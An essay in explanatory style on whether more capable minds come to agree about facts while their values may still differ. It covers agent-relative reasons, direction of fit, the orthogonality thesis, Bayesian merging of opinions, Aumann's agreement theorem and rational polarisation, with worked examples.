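# Does greater intelligence make minds agree about facts while leaving their values free to differ?

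## What would it mean for minds to converge?

Minds converge when their beliefs or values become more alike. Philosophers have long asked whether better reasoning makes minds converge, and artificial intelligence researchers now ask the same about machines. They ask whether any two minds, once capable enough, would hold the same beliefs, and whether they would then share the same values too. These two questions could have different answers.

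Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each have a young daughter and share every belief about both girls, including which is quicker at sums, which is kinder, and how hard each would take a disappointment. Each parent still loves their own daughter more, so if a good school has one place left, each wants it for her. Further information about the girls won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the girls.

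The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described himself in much these terms. In *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), he said that he loved his children before he knew much about their characters, and that he did not think their merits gave them greater worth than many things he loved much less. On his account, his love makes them precious to him. Other philosophers think that love responds to good qualities in the beloved. Van Fossen's *Finite Love* lists universality as a problem for this view, because if a person's qualities make love fitting, it would be fitting for anyone to love that person. Van Fossen defends a version for partners, friends and adult relatives, on which people merit love once their qualities pass a threshold. Even on that version, if it were extended to children, Ana and Ben could agree on the girls' merits and still love one girl each, because both girls could pass the threshold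 and nobody has the capacity to love everyone who does.

The parents need not differ over a fact just because Ana believes "that girl is my daughter" and Ben does not. Ben believes that the girl is Ana's daughter, and for philosophers who recognise no special class of first-person facts, this is the same fact in other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives a parallel example. On this view, a man who says at 6:13 p.m. that a beer now would make him happy expresses the same fact as someone who says that a beer at 6:13 p.m. that day would make that man happy.

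What separates the parents is a kind of reason that philosophers call agent-relative: nobody can state it in full without referring back to the person who has it. An agent-neutral reason needs no such reference. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Thomas Nagel, the difference lies in where the letter p turns up:

- Agent-neutral: for every person p and act A, if A will benefit a child, then p has reason to promote A.
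- Agent-relative: for every person p and act A, if A will benefit p's child, then p has reason to promote A.

Nina Brewer-Davis makes the same point about neighbours. A parent has special reasons towards her child that her neighbour lacks, though the neighbour has such reasons towards her own child. So Ana and Ben can accept exactly the same agent-relative principle and still compete for the school place. "Having the same values" can therefore mean accepting the same principle or aiming at the same outcome. The second sense matters more for predicting what minds will do, and in that sense the parents' values differ.

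### Intelligence and matters of fact

Here, intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, whatever the skill is used for. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it this way and illustrates the definition with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still plan superbly. The definition leaves out good values because including them would make intelligent minds share good values by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

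It also makes "more capable" sound like a position on a single scale, which is a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes a nonlinear model in which excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assumptions about broad capacity. Two minds might both be highly capable but good at different things, and we would then expect them to agree on some subjects well before others.

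A question is a matter of fact if its answer does not depend on what the person answering cares about. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure is a clear case. Moral questions are a disputed case, because moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Many disagreements that look moral are also factual. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. If they came to agree about the consequences, their disagreement would end without either of them changing their values.

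### Beliefs and desires

We try to make our beliefs fit the world, but we try to make the world fit our desires. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates it with a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if the basket and list do not match, the detective amends his list, while the shopper amends the contents of the basket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. *Direction of Fit* notes that some philosophers would like to base Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions on this contrast.

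The example shows why people expect beliefs to converge but are less sure about desires. Two competent detectives who follow the same shopper should end up with the same list, because they both correct their lists to match the same basket. Shoppers in the same shop have no such reason to carry the same list.

The metaphor is hard to turn into a definition, however. Michael Smith proposed distinguishing beliefs from desires by how they respond to contrary appearances. If a door looks open, the belief that it is shut tends to disappear, while the desire for it to be shut tends to last and to move the person to shut it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees a puddle shimmering on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Fred agrees that the black clouds look like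 rain but stays sure that it will not rain. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, wants the 49ers to win only until they start losing. Smith cannot repair the account by saying that the perception must carry conviction, since that would use belief to explain what belief is.

These objections count against direction of fit as an account of what beliefs and desires are. They do less damage to the idea that people hold beliefs and desires to different standards, and Sobel and Copp themselves agree that different norms govern the two. But Fred's case shows that a belief can persist despite evidence against it, so a shared world gives capable minds a reason to agree in their beliefs without guaranteeing that they will. Their desires can also respond to what they learn, as when Sue loses a desire after hearing some news.

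### Values, attachments and interests

*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) defines final value as the value something has for its own sake. Something that is valuable for the sake of something else has instrumental value. Frankfurt mentions a person who cares about social justice only because it makes riots less likely. For that person, justice has instrumental value, and the absence of riots may have final value.

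Value convergence has to mean that final values become more alike, because people who share instrumental values can look as if they agree on everything. Hedonists think a good life consists of pleasant experience, and preference theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Both favour good health, though neither values it for its own sake. Forethought expects this sort of agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their final values more exactly. The hedonist's ideal life might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Bostrom also expects agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

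An attachment is a lasting emotional tie to a particular person, thing, group or idea. The most important part of this definition is that the object is particular. Frankfurt observes that someone devoted to helping the poor can help one poor person instead of another and lose nothing, but a lover accepts no substitute for what they love. People can love a country, a tradition or an ideal in this way, as well as a person. Frankfurt thought that love lies more in the will than in feeling, so his account fits attachments whose feeling has faded as well as passionate ones.

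A mind's interests are what it chooses to spend its attention on. Lange (2022) describes someone who keeps playing the drums although, from an impartial point of view, there are better uses of the time. Minds with the same values can still have different interests. Of two doctors who both want above all to reduce suffering, one may spend a career on malaria and the other on deafness, and each may be glad that the other chose differently.

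### Four positions

People often confuse four claims about whether minds converge. The first is that capable minds come to agree about facts. The second is that their values and attachments then change to fit those facts. The third, a rival to the second, is that values can still differ however much minds agree about facts. The fourth, which isn't directly about facts or values, is that larger minds become more varied in their interests. The main positions combine these claims differently.

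| Position | Matters of fact | Final values and attachments | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full convergence | Capable minds agree | Follow the facts, so capable minds agree here too | Left open |
| Free values | Capable minds agree | Can differ at any level of capability | Left open |
| Growing variety | Left open | Left open | Become more specialised and more varied |
| No guarantee | Agreement depends on starting points and evidence | Agreement depends on starting points and on how minds reflect | Variety depends on circumstances |

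Growing variety is compatible with either full convergence or free values. The two doctors could agree on every question they have both studied, while each also studies questions the other doesn't. Full convergence and free values contradict each other, but only about values.

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a range of positions between them. At one end is full convergence on values, in which there are facts about what everyone should want, and most species that build intergalactic civilisations discover them and come to have similar preferences. In a weaker version, minds are motivated by such facts but also by other drives, so they share moral values and have idiosyncratic ones too. A third possibility is that there are no facts about what everyone should value, though each person's reflection may still settle on a stable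 answer of their own. A fourth is that reflection may not settle at all, and where it leads could depend on the order in which someone meets the arguments, or on whether they drank a cup of coffee beforehand. At the other end, there are no facts even about what is rational. The last two possibilities belong with the no-guarantee position. Dai presents all six alternatives as plausible, without claiming to know which is true.

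### Possible minds and actual minds

Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which humans form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close neighbours in that space because their brains are nearly identical. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds this space contains and leaves open how widely existing minds differ. A mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay is possible, but as far as anyone knows, none exists. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build in practice.

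Confusing the two makes some positions look more opposed than they are. In Dai's most convergent scenario, machines devoted to making paperclips occasionally arise, but they remain a minor presence or more sophisticated minds take them over. The orthogonality thesis could be true in that universe even if most minds shared their values. Forethought makes a comparison with biology, where only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because natural selection favored it. Knowing that many outcomes are possible is little help in predicting which will occur unless one also knows what process selects among them.

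A narrow spread today could also widen later. Forethought points out that two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. The comparison concerns moral reflection, though it also lends some support to the idea that larger minds grow more varied. It assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards one place. If there were moral facts that reflection tended to find, longer reflection might bring people's views together instead.

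### Agreement and its causes

Minds may agree on a claim because it is true and each of them found that out, as when two astronomers separately calculate the date of the next eclipse and arrive at the same day. They may also agree because they drew on the same source, copied one another or came under pressure to conform. Two pupils who read the same misprinted textbook and give the same wrong date for a battle agree just as exactly as the astronomers. The difference is whether they would still have made the claim if it were false. The astronomers would probably have given another date if the eclipse were due on another day, but the pupils would have written what the book said whenever the battle took place.

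Values can converge for the same mixture of reasons. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought compares this with the countries that gave up slave trading under pressure from Britain. For related reasons, it is wary of treating the modern spread of liberal values as the discovery of moral truth. That spread might be a historical accident, an effect of industrial economies, or a response to the rewards of conforming in a world that trades.

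A view adopted under pressure can still be right. Few people now would say that the countries that abolished the slave trade under duress ended up with the wrong view of it. People who at first conform only outwardly often come to believe what they profess, so learning how they formed their convictions requires studying the history, not just surveying what they believe now.

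## Why would more capable minds come to believe the same things?

Factual convergence means that minds' beliefs about matters of fact become more alike as the minds become more capable. The simplest argument for it generalises from the two astronomers, who agree about the eclipse because they both get it right. A question of fact has one right answer and usually many wrong ones. Minds that make mistakes can therefore arrive at different wrong answers, but as they get better at finding the right one, they come to agree.

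### One right answer and many wrong ones

Suppose two minds answer a multiple-choice question with k options. Each has probability p of being right, and a mind that goes wrong is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong options. The chance that both are right is p². The chance that both are wrong is (1 − p)², and when that happens they choose the same wrong option one time in k − 1. So the probability that they agree is

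p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1)

With four options, the numbers come out like this:

| Chance that each is right | Chance that they agree | Chance that they are right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.996 |

Most of the convergence comes late in minds' progress from guessing to always being right. If two minds answer four-option questions independently and are each right half the time, they still disagree on two-thirds of them. On open questions, they agree only about a quarter of the time, because there are so many possible wrong answers that they rarely give the same one.

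The formula assumes that the minds are independent, meaning that once we know p, one mind's answer to a question gives no further clue to the other's. Pupils who share a misprinted textbook break this assumption, and so might AI models that learned from the same text. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every question. If each mind is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is 0.5, but the two minds agree 55% of the time instead of 33%. Tempting wrong answers also raise agreement, because minds that make mistakes tend to choose the same wrong answer. In all these cases agreement rises without any gain in accuracy, so it is weaker evidence of truth.

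The argument applies only to questions with one right answer for everyone, so it does not apply to Ana's and Ben's preferences about the last school place.

### Inquiry and how things are

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". In one of his examples, three investigators measure the speed of light, one from transits of Venus, another from eclipses of Jupiter's moons and a third from an experiment on Earth. Their first results may differ, but the results move towards a common value as each investigator improves their method.

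In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce considered whether a community could settle its opinions by letting an authority impose them. He thought this would eventually fail because some would notice that people in other countries and other ages had believed something else. He favoured the scientific method because it lets something outside human opinion determine what people believe.

One objection is that some facts have left no trace. Nobody will ever discover whether Cleopatra ate figs on the morning of her tenth birthday, yet she either did or didn't. Peirce replied that we have no business assuming, of any particular question, that investigation would never answer it if people carried it far enough. In later work he treated convergence more as a hope that inquirers adopt when they take up a question. That hope is a sensible policy for inquirers, but it gives little reason to predict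 that they will converge. The objection does less harm to factual convergence than to Peirce's account of truth, because capable minds could agree that the evidence about Cleopatra's breakfast is gone and share the same uncertainty about the figs.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), asked what would explain convergence if it happened. In science, he argued, the best explanation of why investigators agree would involve the idea that their answer represents how things are. He allowed that people might come to agree about ethics too, but he thought the best explanation would be different. For example, they might have needed shared rules to live together. His contrast would therefore hold even if everyone agreed about ethics. Like the test that separates the astronomers from the pupils, it concerns whether the facts themselves brought about the agreement.

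Williams considered an objection he associated with the philosopher Richard Rorty. If we ask why physicists agree that there are electrons, the answer "because there are electrons" seems only to repeat what the physicists believe. We can't say anything about the world without using our beliefs about it. Williams replied that some of our beliefs depend much less than others on our own peculiarities. Physics and biology can describe light and eyes in terms that a creature with quite different eyes could also accept, and they can explain why grass looks green to humans but might not to that creature. Such an explanation does more than repeat the belief, because it shows how observers with different viewpoints come to agree. Williams doubted that anyone could explain ethical beliefs in a way that also supported them.

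If he was right on both counts, one reason to expect capable minds to agree about electrons does not apply to ethics. A moral realist could accept everything he wrote about science and dispute only his claim about ethics.

### Learning from the same evidence

Neither philosopher proved that inquirers will converge. Mathematicians have produced such proofs for Bayesian reasoners, who hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability when evidence arrives. A reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities they assign before seeing that evidence.

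Cora and Dan are about to watch someone toss a bent coin many times. Cora expects it to land heads about one time in ten, and Dan expects nine times in ten. We can write their priors as Beta(1, 9) and Beta(9, 1), which treat Cora as having already seen one imaginary head and nine imaginary tails, and Dan nine heads and one tail. The probability each gives to heads on the next toss is the number of heads, real and imaginary, divided by the total number of tosses, real and imaginary. After seven heads in ten real tosses, Cora's probability is 8/20 and Dan's is 16/20.

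| Tosses | Heads | Cora's probability of heads | Dan's probability of heads | How strongly the tosses favour Dan's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 39 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.645 | 0.718 | about 480 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.694 | 0.702 | about 820 to 1 |

The gap between them after n tosses is 8/(n + 10), however the coin falls. The last column shows the ratio of the probability Dan gave in advance to the exact sequence that occurred to the probability Cora gave it. Dan's prior was better for this coin, so the ratio rises early on, but if heads keep coming up 70% of the time, it levels off near 880 to 1. New tosses then barely distinguish between the two priors, because Cora and Dan now give almost the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

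David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general version in 1962. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two reasoners assign in advance to everything that might happen in an endless sequence of observations. Suppose that whenever P assigns zero probability to something, Q does too. Then, with probability one according to Q,

sup |P(E | first n observations) − Q(E | first n observations)| → 0 as n → ∞

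Here "sup" is the largest disagreement over any event E, including events in the distant future. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) sums up the result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

Absolute continuity is the condition that keeps the reasoners from being too opinionated. When it holds in both directions, neither reasoner rules out anything the other thinks possible, and each can be certain that their opinions will merge. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* describes the one-way condition as one reasoner being no more dogmatic than the other. As she explains, Kalai and Lehrer later proved the converse, so no weaker condition guarantees merging in this strong sense. The possibilities that neither may rule out include facts about the whole infinite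 sequence of observations. Someone certain that a coin's long-run share of heads is 30% and someone certain that it is 75% both allow for any finite run of tosses, but neither will ever change their mind about the long-run share.

Her own results concern reasoners with limited computing power, which is closer to the situation of actual minds. They use a precise definition of a random sequence as one that has the right long-run statistics but no pattern a computer could exploit. For nearly all the standard versions of this definition, if two such reasoners agree about which sequences would count as random, their opinions almost surely merge. Agreeing about which sequences would count as random amounts to expecting the same broad regularities in nature.

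Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two reasoners, much like Cora and Dan, watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but their largest disagreement over any event in the infinite run of future tosses, which began at 0.99, is still 0.23. In a second simulation, with 80 coins that the more sceptical reasoner would have thought typical, the largest disagreement still averages 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. It falls most slowly for coins that almost never land heads, a kind the other reasoner had thought extremely unlikely.

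The guarantee also depends on what the reasoners themselves expect. Cora and Dan spread their probability smoothly over every possible bias, so each gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65. As QuantEcon points out, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover a coin with that bias. Cora's and Dan's opinions would still merge, but this follows from another result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both opinions approach the same bell curve as data accumulate.

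More capable minds would probably come closer to meeting the conditions of the 1962 theorem, because they could collect more evidence and would be less likely to have ruled out the truth by never thinking of it. But the theorem applies to minds that see the same data. Minds with different interests may study different data, and would then have to learn from each other.

### Forecasters who keep disagreeing

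Another argument requires no condition on anyone's prior. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wrote in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as new data accumulate. Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, study a version of this claim in which two people who predict the same events will make similar predictions in the long run if either does a satisfactory job.

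The case of squared error shows why. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain and another gives 50%, and we score each by the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. A third person who simply forecasts 70%, halfway between them, has a penalty of 0.09. If it stays dry, the two penalties average 0.53 and the third person's is 0.49. Either way the third person does better than the average of the two by 0.04, which is a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts:

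average penalty − penalty of the midpoint = (gap)²/4

If the two forecasters stay 0.4 apart for 1,000 days, the third person finishes at least 40 points ahead of one of them, without knowing anything about the weather. So two forecasters who keep disagreeing by this much cannot both be hard to beat.

The result depends partly on how forecasts are scored. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome. One forecaster always predicts heads with certainty and the other always predicts tails. Each loses half a point per toss on average, as would anyone else, whatever they forecast. Dawid and Vovk show that, with this penalty, no strategy guarantees that either the two forecasters come to agree or one particular forecaster falls further and further behind. They do prove a weaker result, that at any sufficiently late time either the two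 forecasts are close or at least one forecaster is well behind, but the two may keep taking turns at being behind.

Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, extends the idea to forecasts of the entire future. Two forecasters offer bets at the odds they believe in, and a sceptic bets play money against each of them without ever going into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts converge or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. Unlimited winnings discredit a forecaster because they show that the odds did not fit what happened. The result does not assume absolute continuity.

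Vovk connects this to Peirce. If truth is agreement with reality, and forecasts that nobody can beat agree with reality, then true forecasts must converge. This supports factual convergence more directly than the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because it starts from success at prediction, which is part of what intelligence means here. But capable minds need not agree about everything. Two physicists, for example, can favour different interpretations of quantum mechanics and still forecast the same result for every experiment they ever run.

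### Learning from each other's opinions

Minds that have seen different evidence can still reach agreement by talking, and they may not need to describe their evidence. Suppose somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks John and Mary how likely it is to be the 1 or the 4. Mary knows whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). John knows only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card is the 1.

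1. Mary says 1/2. She would have said this about a high card too, so John learns nothing.
2. John, who knows that the card is the 1, 2 or 3, says 1/3. Everyone can now tell that it is not the 4.
3. Mary says 1/2 again. This time John learns something. If the card had been high, Mary would have worked out that it was the 3, and she would have said 0.
4. John concludes that the card is low, and also says 1/2.

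Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. A conversation like John and Mary's can therefore settle only in agreement. They could hold different probabilities before they talked because those probabilities were not yet common knowledge.

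Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with a different John and Mary, who have both glimpsed a car speeding away and are estimating its age. In every situation where it is common knowledge that John's estimate is X and Mary's is Y, John has some good reason to say X. So if he forgot the reason and knew only that he was in one of these situations, he should still say X. Likewise, Mary should still say Y if she knew only this. But then they would have the same information, and since they also have the same prior, they would have to give the same estimate. So X must equal Y.

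The theorem implies that when two Bayesians with a common prior disagree, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice answering 90%. Alice should then expect Bob to go up to 90% on average, rather than only to 10% or 15%. He might end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Real arguments rarely go like this. Cowen and Hanson observe that if John says a car is six years old and Mary says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will still be above three.

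One might suspect that honest people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. Aaronson suspected this himself when he began work on the problem, and proved otherwise. For two people with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, a number of messages on the order of

1/(δε²)

is enough. Cowen and Hanson put this in figures. After exchanging about a thousand bits, two Bayesians have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10 percentage points. After about a million bits, they have less than a 1% chance of differing by more than one point. What makes the result surprising is that the amount each person knows does not appear in the formula, so two people with a lifetime of reading behind them need no more messages than two beginners. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends results of this kind to people who reveal only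 what they would do, instead of their estimates.

The calculations are much harder than the conversation itself. Aaronson also gives a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power, but it is impractical because its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Greater capability should help, because a mind with more computing power can come closer to the ideal conversation.

People can agree and still be wrong. Two people who ignored all their evidence and always said 50% would agree from the start. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says it is an open question when the estimate people agree on is also approximately correct. In the card game, John and Mary end up as accurate as if they had told each other everything, but Aumann's theorem alone does not guarantee this.

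### Is disagreement honest?

People constantly disagree, and they know that they do. Cowen and Hanson use Aumann's theorem to argue that most of this disagreement is dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people violate standards of rationality that they apply to others, even if no one lies about what they believe.

They first argue that the theorem applies more widely than it seems to. John and Mary need not be certain that the other is honest. If each thinks there is only a small chance of lying or misunderstanding, only a small difference between their estimates can be rational. John and Mary can also be biased, as long as some rational part of each mind treats the rest as unreliable advice, as a sensible chief executive might treat reports from biased staff. A version of the theorem applies even to people who cannot do the full calculations, if they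 try to get as close as they can to what a Bayesian would believe.

The assumption of a common prior does matter. If people can rationally start from different priors, they can rationally go on disagreeing, and philosophers and economists dispute how far rational priors may differ. Cowen and Hanson avoid this dispute by asking which differences people accept in practice. They doubt that genes could supply a separate opinion on every disputed topic, because there are far more such topics than bits of information in human DNA. But genes could easily supply a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Combined with the accidents of mood and framing that affect everyone's first impressions, this belief would produce endless disagreements.

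There is some evidence that people believe they are better than their peers. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Yet people readily criticise others for holding flattering opinions of themselves without good grounds. According to this argument, they are condemning a habit that sustains their own disagreements.

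Cowen and Hanson also conclude that people free of this habit are extremely rare or can't recognise one another. If one person in ten thousand were free of it, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations with others chosen at random, about a thousand pairs of such people should have found each other and stopped disagreeing dishonestly. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some cult-like relationships.

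The claim that agreeing pairs hardly exist rests on thin evidence. It comes from the writers' general impression of social life, and people who agree attract less notice than people who argue. Someone can also reject the charge of dishonesty by accepting that everyone may favour their own reasoning and giving up the right to complain when others do it. But few people seem willing to do that, so the charge still applies to most people who disagree and also criticise others for favouring their own reasoning.

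Both papers make observations about clever people that seem to count against factual convergence. Cowen and Hanson think that people with high IQs disagree about as often as anyone else, although they contradict themselves less. Aaronson remarks that the more intelligent two people are, the easier it is to find a topic they disagree about. Neither paper measures this. If it is true, greater intelligence has so far done little to bring people's opinions together, even though the theorems show that agreement can take little effort. Cowen and Hanson blame people's motives. Someone who wants to seem original, or to sell a product, may do better with a belief that is slightly wrong. On this account, more intelligence would make people agree only if they also wanted the truth more than these other things.

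Cowen and Hanson leave room for honest disagreement about values, because their argument extends to moral questions only for people who believe those questions have objectively correct answers. If two such people knowingly keep disagreeing about whether eating meat is wrong, their disagreement needs as much explanation as John and Mary's would if they never agreed on the car's age.

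## When do good reasoners with the same evidence still disagree?

People who want only the truth and reason without mistakes can still disagree if they start from different priors. Studying the same evidence can even make them disagree more.

### Evidence that moves people apart

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example about an election. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, the Reds, and candidates 3 and 4 belong to another, the Blues. Two polling experts, Ella and Felix, give each candidate a probability of winning the election. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries, so they rule out the other two and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

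| | Candidate 1 (Red) | Candidate 2 (Red) | Candidate 3 (Blue) | Candidate 4 (Blue) | Chance of a Red win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Felix, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Ella, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Felix, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Ella thinks the Reds have picked their weaker candidate and the Blues their stronger one. Felix thinks the Reds have picked the strongest candidate in the race. The gap between their views has doubled, although neither has made a mistake.

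Whether this happens depends on each person's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis A is true, divided by its probability if A is false. When Ella starts with a probability for A no higher than Felix's, E moves them apart in opposite directions exactly when

P(E | A) / P(E | not A) is below 1 for Ella and above 1 for Felix

In the election, the ratios are 7/10 and 10/7. The condition also covers long runs of evidence, because we can treat everything the two reasoners have learned as a single event.

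People who agree at first can come to disagree in the same way. Suppose Ella gives some claim G a probability of 0.1 and Felix gives it 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. The coin "matches" G if it lands heads and G is true, or tails and G is false. Ella and Felix both give a match a probability of 1/2. The coin lands heads, so there is a match only if G is true. Ella's probability of a match falls to 0.1 and Felix's rises to 0.9, because the likelihood ratio of heads, given a match versus no match, is 1/9 for her and 9 for him. Tails would have separated them just as far, with Ella at 0.9 and Felix at 0.1, so they knew before the toss that they were about to disagree.

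Ella and Felix had disagreed about G all along, so the coin did not create this disagreement. In the election, too, the largest disagreement between the experts over any event is 1/3 both before and after the news. Nielsen and Stewart vary the starting numbers to show that this largest disagreement can also shrink or grow. In one version it falls from 5/8 to 1/3, although the experts still move apart over which party will win, and in another it grows from 7/24 to 1/3. In both stories, further evidence would bring Ella and Felix into agreement once somebody counted the votes or found out whether G was true.

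The examples undermine the common inference that people who disagree more after seeing the same evidence must be reasoning badly. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies about whether it deters crime, and came to disagree more strongly. Two psychologists later wrote that no rational way of using evidence could produce this. Nielsen and Stewart show that a rational way could, although this does not mean that the people in the experiment reasoned well.

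### Unlimited evidence

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that opinions merge if neither reasoner rules out anything the other thinks possible. Nielsen and Stewart relax this condition. They require only that whatever one reasoner might learn at some finite stage, the other also thought possible, and they let the two differ over what has zero probability in the infinite long run. The evidence must still eventually settle every question the reasoners have opinions about. They prove that a reasoner must then expect one of two outcomes. Either the largest disagreement shrinks to 0, or it grows to 1, which is the most it can be. The reasoner gives zero probability to a lasting gap of 0.6, say, or to a gap that widens and narrows forever. The two chances are

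P(consensus) = δ and P(polarisation) = 1 − δ

where δ is the share of the reasoner's own prior that satisfies the Blackwell–Dubins condition.

Dan, who spread his probability smoothly over every possible bias of the bent coin, gives zero probability to the coin being exactly fair. Suppose Ella gives this a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 smoothly, as Dan does. Then δ is 0.7, and Ella gives a probability of 0.7 to consensus with Dan and 0.3 to polarisation. If the coin is fair, she will become increasingly certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly one-half, while Dan will still give this zero probability.

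This polarisation is milder than it sounds, because Ella and Dan will both come to put the chance of heads on the next toss at very nearly 50%. They disagree about whether the coin is exactly fair, which no finite number of tosses could settle. Dan could prevent the disagreement by giving exact fairness a nonzero probability, however small, before the tosses begin.

Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires people to meet the Blackwell–Dubins condition. When a quantity can vary continuously, everyone has to give zero probability to some possibilities, and they know of no principle that settles which ones for everyone. The condition is also a poor measure of how similar two opinions are. Two people can meet it when one gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but not when one gives it 0.000001 and the other gives it 0.

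*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* defends the condition, agreement about what has probability zero, as a kind of modesty. It argues that scientists should hold opinions that new facts could reconcile, and that when new facts fail to reconcile them, the failure can reveal whose opinion was immodest. This is good advice for people who want to settle a dispute, but it gives little reason to predict that every capable mind will follow it. The condition is also hard to avoid. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, extend merging to people who are unsure of their evidence and to people who hold a range of probabilities instead of one, but they still have to assume this agreement.

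### Doubts about what the evidence means

Disagreement can also last when nobody has ruled out any possibility. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) studies people who are unsure how their evidence relates to the truth.

Suppose Ella and Felix want to know whether a rare fish lives in a lake. They have a detector that flashes for 70% of water samples if the fish is there and for 30% if it is not. But there is a one in ten chance that someone wired the detector backwards, which would swap the two figures. They test samples for as long as they like and find that it flashes 70% of the time. This is what they would see if the fish were there and the detector worked, and also if there were no fish and the detector were backwards. So their odds settle at

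final odds = starting odds × 0.9/0.1

If Ella started at 1/3 and Felix at 2/3, she ends at 0.82 and he ends at 0.95. They now agree about how often the detector will flash in future, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies, but they still disagree about the fish. More samples can't resolve this disagreement, because they reveal only the share of flashes.

If the chance of backwards wiring were only one in a hundred, they would end at 0.980 and 0.995, so this small doubt would leave only a small disagreement. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that, however certain people are about their evidence, there is some way of adding an arbitrarily small doubt that leaves them far apart forever.

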